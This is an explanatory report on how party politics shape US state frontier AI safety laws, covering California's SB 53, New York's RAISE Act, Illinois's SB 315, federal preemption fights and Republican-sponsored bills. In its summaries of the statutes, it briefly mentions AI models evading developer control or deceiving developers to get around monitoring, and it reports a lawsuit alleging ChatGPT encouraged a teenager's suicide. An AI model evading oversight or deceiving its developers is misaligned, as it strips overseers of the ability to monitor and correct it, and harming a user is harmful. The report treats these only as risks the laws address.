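# Party Politics and Frontier AI Safety Bills in US State Legislatures

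## What frontier bills require and how a party pattern is measured

Since 2024, US state legislators have debated a small group of similar bills on the most powerful artificial intelligence systems. The bills require the companies that build these systems to plan for catastrophes, such as an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon, and to report serious incidents to the state. Three states have enacted such laws: California in 2025, New York in 2025 (with amendments in 2026) and Illinois in 2026. In all three, Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers, known as a trifecta. Republican legislators in Utah, Michigan, Tennessee and Nebraska have sponsored similar bills, but those have stalled or been narrowed.

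This appears to be a party pattern. Judging whether party caused it requires knowing what the bills contain and deciding what should count as evidence that an issue has become partisan.

### Frontier models and the duties of their developers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind that runs products like ChatGPT and Claude. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators have used computing power as a stand-in. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) over the whole of a model's training. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of six state bills with international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces that approach to President Biden's executive order on AI. A computing cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second would take about twelve days to reach the threshold.

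Any company that trains a model above the threshold is a frontier developer. The newer laws add a category for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, called large frontier developers, which have the most demanding duties.

These frontier bills are a tiny share of state AI legislation. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) cites a count of 589 bills on private-sector AI in 2025, while *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026), an update from the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, reports a handful of AI safety bills per session. The rest deal with other subjects, such as chatbots, health care and pricing algorithms, and party splits on those bills are poor evidence of party splits on frontier bills.

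California's SB 53 is the template for the other two laws. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter earlier bill, SB 1047. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces from the official record, centres on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

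A large frontier developer's central duty is to write a safety plan, called a "frontier AI framework", and publish it on its website. The framework describes how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does in response, how it uses outside testers, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The company chooses what to promise and breaks the law if it fails to comply, but the state sets no standard for how safe a model must be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for legislators, calls this "a very light-touch approach".

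The developer must also publish a report with each new model, and a large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. The developer has 15 days to notify California's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting serious dangers or violations. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

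The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) went much further. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and required them to be able to shut the model down completely and to hire an outside auditor every year. Violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety carried penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for repeat violations. For a model at the bill's $100 million cost threshold, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

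New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has two versions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which legislators passed in June 2025, also banned releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) repealed that text and replaced it with one close to California's. This second bill is a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill with the changes a governor negotiates in return for signing. The new text has no whistleblower section or audit duty.

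Illinois does require a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, publish a redacted copy of the audit report and send it to the state, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). (Their figures for New York, 100 people and $100 million in computing costs, come from the 2025 text and no longer apply.) According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), whistleblower protection and a company disclosure filing start in January 2027, and the safety framework and audits start a year later.

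| Bill | Models and developers | Harm to prevent | Main duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | Published safety protocol; shutdown capability; no release at unreasonable risk; yearly outside audit; incident reports in 72 hours; whistleblower protection | Governor Newsom vetoed it, 29 September 2024 |
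| SB 53, California, 2025 | Over 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million revenue | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Published framework; report on each new model; incident reports in 15 days; whistleblower protection | Newsom signed it, 29 September 2025; in force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York, as passed in June 2025 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | Published safety protocol; no release at unreasonable risk; incident reports in 72 hours | Governor Hochul signed it, 19 December 2025; the amendment replaced it before it took effect |
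| RAISE Act, New York, as amended in March 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Published framework; report on each new model; incident reports in 72 hours; ownership disclosure | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Published framework; report on each new model; incident reports in 72 hours; whistleblower protection; yearly outside audit | Governor Pritzker signed it, 6 July 2026; takes effect in January 2027 and January 2028 |

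A legislator could consistently oppose SB 1047 and support SB 53, because SB 1047 could have kept a product off the market, while SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. CSIS concludes that the strictest proposals failed and that milder ones, closer to what the companies already did, became law. Any comparison of party votes across these bills is therefore also a comparison of strict bills with lenient ones.

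### Partisan coding and its four signs

Partisan coding is the process by which people come to see and treat a policy as belonging to one party, whatever its content. Republicans who oppose a bill because it imposes costs on business are disagreeing with its content. But if they oppose it because Democrats in California wrote the first such bill, and would have accepted the same text from a fellow Republican, the policy has acquired a party label. These two kinds of opposition can look identical to an outside observer.

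A bill's party label can appear in who sponsors it, who votes for it, what legislators say about it, and how voters and the national parties regard it. These four indicators do not always match.

Sponsorship is the easiest measure to check. LegiScan, a bill-tracking service, tags SB 1047 as a "Partisan Bill (Democrat 4-0)" (*Bill Texts*, 2024), gives SB 53 a similar tag (*CA SB53*, 2025), and tags SB 315 as a "Broadly Bipartisan Bill" (*IL SB0315*, 2026). In New York, the printed RAISE Act lists two Republican senators, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, as sponsors. BillTrack50 (2025), another tracking service, still listed Palumbo after the governor signed the bill.

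But sponsorship and votes can show different party patterns. SB 53 had only Democratic sponsors, yet the California Senate first passed it with no votes against. Sponsor lists are also a loose measure of commitment. Senator Cristina Castro joined the sponsors of SB 315 on 30 May 2026, a day after LegiScan recorded the bill as having cleared both chambers. Where Democrats hold large majorities, a bill's author may see little reason to seek Republican sponsors, so an all-Democratic list could mean that Republicans refused or that nobody asked them.

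Two supporters of a bill can argue for it differently even at the same event. When Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he complained that many in Washington were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", as the Springfield Business Journal (2026) reported. He named Congress and the president but not the Republican Party, which controlled both. At the same ceremony, the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, made an argument that didn't refer to any party, comparing the law with the safeguards that governments built around cars, electricity and air travel, according to the Daily Herald (2026).

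Outside observers also describe that law differently. The conservative Washington Examiner called it "bipartisan legislation" in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026), while MultiState described Illinois as the "third major blue state" (one that leans Democratic) to monitor frontier developers. Both descriptions are accurate, because the Examiner was referring to the legislators who backed the bill and MultiState to the state's partisan lean. At the national level, the Republican Trump administration has opposed state regulation of AI developers in general, regardless of who votes for it.

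### The party gap

Votes have one advantage over the other signs, which is that every member of a chamber faces the same question on the same day. A single number can summarize how far apart the parties were. The party gap is the share of all Democratic members who voted aye minus the share of all Republican members who voted aye, in percentage points:

party gap = 100 × (Democratic ayes ÷ all Democratic members − Republican ayes ÷ all Republican members)

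A gap of 100 means every Democrat and no Republican voted aye. Zero means the parties supported the bill at equal rates, and a negative number means Republicans supported it at a higher rate.

Suppose a hypothetical chamber has 60 Democrats and 40 Republicans. On one bill, 54 Democrats vote aye, none vote no and 6 do not vote. Among Republicans, 12 vote aye, 4 vote no and 24 do not vote. Democratic support is 54 out of 60, or 90 percent, and Republican support is 12 out of 40, or 30 percent, so the party gap is 60 percentage points.

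If only members who voted are counted, Democratic support becomes 54 out of 54, or 100 percent, and Republican support becomes 12 out of 16, or 75 percent. The gap falls to 25 points, and most Republicans appear to have supported the bill even though most did not vote for it.

The larger figure is better because an abstention has the same effect as a no vote. The California Constitution requires a majority of each house's whole membership to pass a bill, or 41 votes in the 80-seat Assembly and 21 in the 40-seat Senate, regardless of how many members are present. New York and Illinois have the same kind of rule. In the invented chamber, a bill needs 51 ayes and this one got 66. If 16 of those members had not voted, it would have failed with 50 ayes and 4 noes. A member who dislikes a bill but would rather not offend its author or its opponents can abstain.

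Some members who do not vote are ill or travelling, but the formula counts them the same as those who are reluctant. The gap is also less stable in small caucuses. In a group of ten Republicans, one sick senator moves it by ten points.

### The limits of roll calls

Lopsided votes are common in state legislatures because many bills are uncontroversial and leaders seldom schedule a floor vote they expect to lose. A near-unanimous vote for a frontier bill is therefore weaker evidence of cross-party concern than it seems. One useful baseline would be the party gap on other technology or business bills in the same chamber and year.

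A minority party may also risk nothing by voting aye. Under a Democratic trifecta, Republican votes rarely decide whether a bill passes, so a Republican can vote aye to please constituents or a colleague, or vote no, without changing the result. Voting aye probably became riskier for Republicans after December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order directed against state AI laws. A Republican aye in Illinois in May 2026 would therefore be somewhat stronger evidence of support than one in New York in June 2025.

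The most serious problem is that a bill's text changes between votes. Illinois's SB 315 is the extreme case. When introduced in January 2025, it made technical changes to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*, and a Senate floor amendment added the AI text only in May 2026. LegiScan lists five amended versions of California's SB 1047 between the Senate's vote in May 2024 and the final votes in August.

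SB 53 changed even more. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a Senate analysis, Assembly amendments of 5 September 2025 added the transparency act itself. The Senate had voted for the bill in May with no votes against, before it contained its central duties, so that vote is very weak evidence of how senators viewed those duties. The Assembly privacy committee had also approved an earlier version, which included outside audits from 2030 and penalties of up to $10 million. By September the bill no longer included the audits, and its maximum penalty was $1 million.

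In California, the votes on the final text are the Assembly's floor vote and the Senate's concurrence vote, which accepts the Assembly's amendments. New York's votes are harder to interpret because legislators voted in June 2025 on a version of the RAISE Act that never took effect. The 2026 amendment replaced that strict version with a milder one, so a supporter of the original might have regretted the change and an opponent might have welcomed it.

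Three explanations could explain the pattern. The first is party ideology. If Democrats are more willing than Republicans to regulate business, the gap between the parties should be wide wherever these bills come to a vote, whether or not AI companies are nearby. The second is a safety concern that crosses party lines. In that case, the Republicans who sponsor and vote for these bills are sincere, and something other than the views of state legislators, such as pressure from Washington, has stopped the Republican bills. The third is the location of the industry. If legislators respond to the companies, jobs and tax revenue in their own state, their positions should depend more on the industry's presence there than on which party is in control.

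## The federal Republican case that these are blue-state laws

Since 2025, Republican leaders in Washington have argued that state AI laws are the work of a few Democratic states and that federal law should preempt, or override, them. The main advocates have been David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto in January 2025, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. If they are right, the pattern in the states exists simply because frontier bills are Democratic policy.

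The strongest version of the federal Republican argument is that a state that regulates how companies build AI models is regulating national commerce, because a company may build a model in one state, train it in another and sell it in all fifty. Companies cannot afford to leave the California market and will not build a separate model for each state, so the strictest states write the rules for Texans and Floridians, who never voted for those states' legislators. Republicans add that the strict states are Democratic and their rules reflect Democratic priorities, and that Chinese companies bear none of the costs of complying with these rules and may overtake American ones.

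Each of these claims could be true of some state AI laws and false of the frontier laws.

### AI as interstate commerce

Sacks made this claim in a post on X on 8 December 2025. The conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2025) reported that he described companies developing, training and delivering models across state lines and wrote, "that is clearly interstate commerce". He concluded that the framers of the Constitution meant the federal government to regulate such activity.

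This is hard to dispute as a description of the industry, and it gives Congress the power to pass a national AI law, but it does not follow that states must stay out until Congress acts. Under a doctrine called the dormant commerce clause, courts have read the Constitution's commerce clause as placing some limits on state laws even where Congress has done nothing. Those limits are narrow, according to Bullock (2025) in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, a commentary for the legal think tank LawAI. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that state laws generally survive unless they deliberately favor in-state businesses over outsiders. The frontier laws do not do this, and California's law, if anything, falls hardest on California companies.

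Supporters of preemption prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets courts strike down an even-handed state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has used this test against proposals such as New York's RAISE Act, arguing that they would do little for residents' safety. Bullock replied that weighing a safety law's costs and benefits is a legislature's job, and predicted that the best-known frontier laws would survive a challenge, though no court has yet tested this.

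### A few states setting rules for the whole country

At an Axios summit in September 2025, Cruz asked whether Americans wanted Governor Gavin Newsom of California, Mayor Karen Bass of Los Angeles and Zohran Mamdani, then the Democratic candidate for mayor of New York, "setting the rules for AI", according to a transcript on Gigafact. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the same week that the federal government did not want California writing national AI rules, according to Akin Gump's *Politico AI/Tech Summit* (2025). Newsom's office replied in a press release, the Governor of California's *Californication of AI?* (2025), which told Cruz to "be quiet" because California was first in AI and hardly denied that the state has unusual influence.

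Some Democrats have also worried about conflicting state rules. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told a congressional hearing that Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had asked Congress to preempt state laws like the one Colorado had passed (Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads*).

The three frontier laws support half of this claim. New York and Illinois adopted California's thresholds and definitions, so one state's choices spread. But because they copied California, the result looks little like the "fifty different states running in fifty different directions" that Sacks described in an interview that Insurance Journal (2025) republished from Bloomberg. Some differences remain, such as reporting deadlines and Illinois's audits, but a large developer can handle most of them by following the strictest rule everywhere. This adds compliance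 costs and gives the strictest state national influence, but the states' requirements do not contradict each other.

The tech trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but only a handful were frontier bills. The related complaint that a patchwork of state laws hurts start-ups is also weak against frontier bills, since the computing threshold and the revenue line exempt small companies from the heaviest duties.

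On the *All-In* podcast in the autumn of 2025, Sacks said that SB 53 was not bad by itself but that trouble would come when every state wrote its own reporting rules, as MeriTalk reported. He also said that red-state proposals generally had a "lighter touch". Yet the White House opposed Utah's HB 286, a Republican bill with the same computing threshold as SB 53, as "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). This suggests that the administration objected to state regulation of developers as such, whichever party sponsored it.

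### The charge of ideology

On 16 December 2025, Sacks accused blue states of "trying to insert their woke ideology in AI models". In Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*, his example was Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to guard against algorithmic discrimination. This occurs when a system, such as one that screens job applicants, treats people worse because they belong to a protected group or has worse results for that group. Sacks argued that developers cannot foresee every use of their models, so to avoid liability they would have to add a "DEI layer" (for diversity, equity and inclusion) that alters the models' answers.

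This is a coherent objection to Colorado's law, though it is partly a prediction about how companies would respond. Sacks's other example is weaker. In his December post, he blamed such meddling for "black George Washington", a reference to a version of Google's Gemini that depicted historical figures as ethnically diverse. Google released that version in early 2024, before Colorado enacted its law.

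The White House extended the charge to California when Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December. In a fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House accused "States such as California and Colorado" of considering rules that would "insert left-wing ideology" into AI systems, but it named no California bill. In the order itself, reproduced in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump gave Colorado's law as his only example of ideological bias.

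An earlier draft of the order, which leaked on 19 November, shows more clearly what the White House disliked about SB 53. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Conceptual Redline of Draft AI Executive Order and Final Order*, the draft called SB 53 a "complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" that rested on speculation about catastrophe, and directed the complaint about DEI only at Colorado. It also blamed a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning that people were stoking fear of AI to obtain rules that suited them. The signed order contains neither the passage on SB 53 nor that phrase.

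The charge of ideology was aimed at Colorado's law and does not apply to frontier bills. SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 address weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, not how a model should treat protected groups or discuss politics. A critic can still call the fear of catastrophe exaggerated, or suspect the motives of those who promote it, but neither objection is about "woke AI". The White House mentioned California and Colorado in the same sentence, and so attached the party label of Colorado's law to a California law with a different purpose.

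### Competition with China

Trump predicted in the fact sheet that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, a summary of his appearances in September 2025, Cruz said that the American and European economies were nearly the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50 percent larger. He attributed the difference to shale energy and to the technology industry, which he said Europe had "killed" by requiring companies to get approval in advance.

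Even if Cruz is right about Europe, the frontier laws that states have enacted do not require advance approval. The release bans in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act came closer to requiring it, but neither ban took effect.

CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that this estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, including rules for businesses that use AI, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of requiring safety plans from a few large developers.

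Some Republicans in Congress evidently do not think those duties would make the United States lose the race with China. In June 2026, three House Republicans helped write a federal bill that would impose nearly the same duties nationwide. The China argument is then only a case against having many versions of the rules, and the current versions differ little.

### The Senate vote and the Republican dissenters

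The first attempt to override state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium, which Republicans tried to pass in the summer of 2025 as part of a large budget bill. The bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, so Republicans could pass it without Democratic votes. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that having 50 states "hyper-regulating AI" would endanger national security, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. The conservative Club for Growth said that "states like California & Colorado shouldn’t regulate AI to death", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*.

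The Texas Tribune (2025) reported in late June that most of the Senate's 47 Democrats opposed the moratorium, so a handful of the 53 Republicans could defeat it. Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin broke with their party, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have cut the moratorium to five years and added exemptions. The compromise collapsed after Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large conservative following, and others protested to Blackburn's office.

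On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. That count overstates the dissent, because the compromise had already failed and even Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it. Better evidence of dissent is that a group of Republicans had already made the moratorium impossible to pass.

Their reasons varied. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said she could not "imagine destroying federalism" by barring states from making AI laws for a decade. Senator John Cornyn worried about what would happen to Texas's new AI law, although he was also reluctant to impose federal rules. Bannon distrusted the companies: "You just can’t let these tech bros not have any regulations for a decade." According to MeriTalk, Sacks gave a similar explanation, saying Republicans did not want to appear to side with "Big Tech," which he said had censored them during the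 pandemic. He expected more of them to support preemption once they saw what blue states were doing.

The dissenters were protecting their own states' right to regulate AI, mostly for reasons other than frontier safety. None of their arguments defended frontier bills. No state had enacted one by July 2025, and California's SB 53 did not yet contain its central duties. Their dissent shows that the blue-state argument could not unite the party, but it is weak evidence that Republicans in Congress wanted laws on catastrophic risk.

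In the autumn, Cruz cited California's new AI laws as a reason to try again for federal preemption (Punchbowl News, *Cruz says California AI laws should spur preemption*). By 19 November, Republicans were circulating new preemption language (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). By 21 November, top Republicans had rejected Trump's proposal to ban state AI regulation (Nusca 2025, *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation*). Party leaders failed to get the preemption language into the annual defense bill, and Trump turned to an executive order instead.

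### The executive order and the courts

A president generally cannot cancel state laws by executive order, so Executive Order 14365 directed federal agencies to put pressure on the states. It created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States with listed laws would lose any money from a federal broadband program that they had planned to spend on things other than building networks. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to look for grounds to preempt state laws.

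The order doesn't mention SB 53, but several of its provisions could reach frontier laws. The Commerce Department's list must include laws that may compel developers to "disclose or report information" in ways that violate the Constitution, and frontier laws consist largely of disclosure and reporting requirements. The order also directed the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state laws. Bullock presumed that the same provision in the draft order was aimed at SB 53 and the RAISE Act. He doubted that the FCC had the authority, and cited a strong supporter of preemption who had called the idea "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Trump promised not to seek preemption of state laws on child safety, on data centers (with an exception for general permitting reforms) or on the state's own use of AI, but he made no such promise for laws on catastrophic risk.

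The threat to broadband money may mainly deter Republican states, even though the White House justified it by pointing to blue ones. During the fight over the moratorium, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry argued that small conservative states with large rural populations need those funds, while California and New York can afford to do without them. Bullock added that politicians in red states have more reason to avoid a conflict with Trump. The penalty could therefore widen the gap between red and blue states.

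The lawsuits have targeted the law that drew the administration's complaints about ideology. The day after Trump signed the order, Sacks said he was unsure whether the government would challenge California or New York, and called Colorado's law "probably the most excessive". The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's law. The legislature rewrote it before any court ruled, and Polis signed the milder version on 14 May 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a review of the preemption fight dated 29 November 2026, mentions no other Justice Department suit. By then, SB 53 had been in force for almost eleven months. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect, so a challenge to them may still come.

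The FTC followed on 1 July 2026, when it voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. Its theory is that federal law, which bans deceptive business practices, overrides state rules that make a company alter a model's truthful answers, because such rules force the company to deceive customers. The FTC applied this to laws like Colorado's original act, which Colorado had by then replaced. The privacy group EPIC told the FTC that it had no authority to preempt state law. The theory also has little bearing on frontier laws, because reporting a safety incident does not change what a model tells its users.

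### From the White House framework to the FRONTIER Act

Only Congress can clearly displace state laws, and on 20 March 2026 the White House sent it a four-page framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, said the first step was one national framework "so we can avoid a patchwork", according to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*. Blackburn had opposed federal preemption in 2025, and her compromise with Cruz had collapsed that summer, but she praised the framework and promoted her own bill to "codify the President's agenda".

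Another proposal was bipartisan. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two more members from each party released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version.

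That version closely resembled California's SB 53. It used the same $500 million revenue threshold and definition of catastrophe, and required the same kind of published safety framework. Its maximum penalty was $1 million per day, compared with $1 million per violation in SB 53. Three Republicans had therefore accepted most of a law that their party's leaders called a blue-state imposition, provided that states lost the power to go further.

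Safety groups objected mostly to this condition. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor for state AI laws "into a federal ceiling". The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed the preemption. In a joint letter, 203 state legislators also opposed the preemption.

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. They introduced the one on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. According to Broadband Breakfast, section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas cover most of what the three state laws require. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bar would apply to existing laws. States would keep their general laws, their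 protections for minors, and their rules for businesses and people who use AI.

On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that reverses section 9(b). It uses floor preemption, meaning that the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

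| Proposal in Congress | State laws it would override | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, June 2025 | Most state AI laws, for ten years | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on how companies develop AI models, for three years | The authors split it into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | No House floor vote |
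| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Summary published, but no full text |

### Preemption after the midterms

The 3 November 2026 midterms gave Democrats at least a 259–173 majority in the House and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. From January they will decide which preemption bills reach a vote, so a moratorium like the 2025 one has almost no chance, and Trahan could advance her revision without Obernolte.

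To pass the bill, Democrats would need at least four Republican senators, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Trump could also veto it, and he has reason to, since a floor would leave California free to go beyond the national standard. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would then need 11 Republicans in the Senate and, counting only the House seats already decided, 31 in the House.

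Republicans control Congress until January. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. After January, the administration can continue with measures that don't require Congress, including lawsuits, conditions on grants and the FTC's policy statement.

Sacks and Cruz wanted a national standard to protect Republican states from California's rules. But Trahan's version, a federal floor, would put states with no frontier law, including every Republican-led state, under federal duties close to California's, while Democratic states could add to them. Companies would have one national minimum but could still face different state rules above it. Courts or regulators would also have to decide which state laws count as "more protective", which is unclear when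 one state requires faster reports and another requires audits.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel in Washington on 1 December, neither Alan Butler of EPIC nor Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's HB 286, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Matt Schruers of CCIA expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. Fiefia also conceded part of Sacks's case, saying that catastrophic risks that cross state lines are a federal matter. But he said Congress has not acted on them, and he plans to bring his bill back in Utah's next session.

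## Republican state legislators who sponsored frontier bills

The Republicans in Congress who stopped the 2025 moratorium were mostly defending the states' right to regulate AI, not any law on catastrophic risk. Four Republican state legislators went further and introduced frontier bills: Sarah Lightner in Michigan in June 2025, and Doug Fiefia in Utah, Tanya Storer in Nebraska and Ken Yager in Tennessee in early 2026. None has become law.

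The bills sponsored by Republicans suggest that frontier AI safety is not purely a Democratic cause. But a bill needs only one willing sponsor, so the arguments the sponsors made, who joined them and where each bill failed matter more than sponsorship alone.

### The Republican case for the bills

Storer made the fullest argument that transparency is a light form of regulation. At a hearing in February 2026, she said her bill would not hold back start-ups because it applied only to the largest developers, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered*. "Nebraska has an opportunity to lead, not with heavy-handed regulation, but with transparency," she said. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that promotes these bills, said at the same hearing that most legislators lack the expertise to write technical rules for AI. He wanted companies to write their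 own safety standards and the state to enforce them. A conservative who doubts that governments understand technology could accept this approach more easily than a safety standard set by the state.

Fiefia argued more from distrust of the companies. On the House floor he told the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide and whose family has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* reports that Fiefia said OpenAI had released the chatbot two weeks early to beat a competitor and had not followed its own safety protocols. Whether or not his account is right, it is an argument for holding companies to their published safety plans, as frontier bills do.

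He also defended the states' right to act. "Silencing states is not the answer," he said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026), adding that he supported a federal standard but that his job was to protect his constituents. In keeping with this position, the three bills from 2026 each let state officials accept compliance with a comparable federal standard in place of at least some state requirements. This partly answered the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, since federal rules could replace state ones once Congress acted.

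Child protection was the most prominent argument in all three states. The Memphis Flyer reported that Yager and his House partner, Jason Zachary, presented the Tennessee bill as a way to make large AI companies plan for dangers to minors. Lightner's earlier Michigan bill did not focus on children.

### Michigan's HB 4668

Lightner's bill required large developers to publish and follow protocols against "critical risk". Gander Newsroom (2025) reported that the term meant a risk of death or serious harm to more than 100 people, or of more than $100 million in damage. The bill set its threshold by spending instead of computing power. It covered companies that spent more than $100 million a year developing foundation models (general-purpose models that can be adapted to many tasks) and at least $5 million on a single one.

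*The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer 2025) compared the Michigan bill with the versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act that legislators were considering that summer. Of the three, only the Michigan bill would have required an outside audit every year. It also protected whistleblowers, unlike the RAISE Act, but it did not require companies to report safety incidents, as the other two did. Its Republican sponsor proposed yearly audits a year before Illinois put them into law.

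The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025), as introduced, lists Lightner as its sponsor and has no cosponsors. However, Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) reported in July that the measure had attracted support from both parties.

Some on the right in Michigan opposed the bill. The free-market Mackinac Center attacked both it and Lightner's companion bill, HB 4667, which would have created felonies and mandatory prison sentences for criminal uses of AI. The center's *AI bills in Michigan House follow heavy handed and punitive regulatory approach* predicted that the two bills would drive AI development out of the state, probably to China or other Asian economies.

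A Michigan House committee approved HB 4668 on 11 September 2025, but the bill went back to committee a week later, according to the bill-tracking service LegiPlex (2025). LegiList's *HB 4668* (2026) still showed it there in March 2026. The bill will expire when the two-year session ends in December unless the legislature acts first. Democrats held the Senate and governorship, but the Republican-controlled House let the bill stall about three months before President Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws.

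### Why the later bills added child safety

The 2026 bills combined duties on catastrophic risk with duties on child safety. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* found this combination in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, so Democrats used it too. Republicans had an additional reason to use it, because Trump's order exempted state child-safety laws from the federal preemption he wanted. Storer told her colleagues that her bill therefore complied with the order, and Doris made a similar argument for the Tennessee bill.

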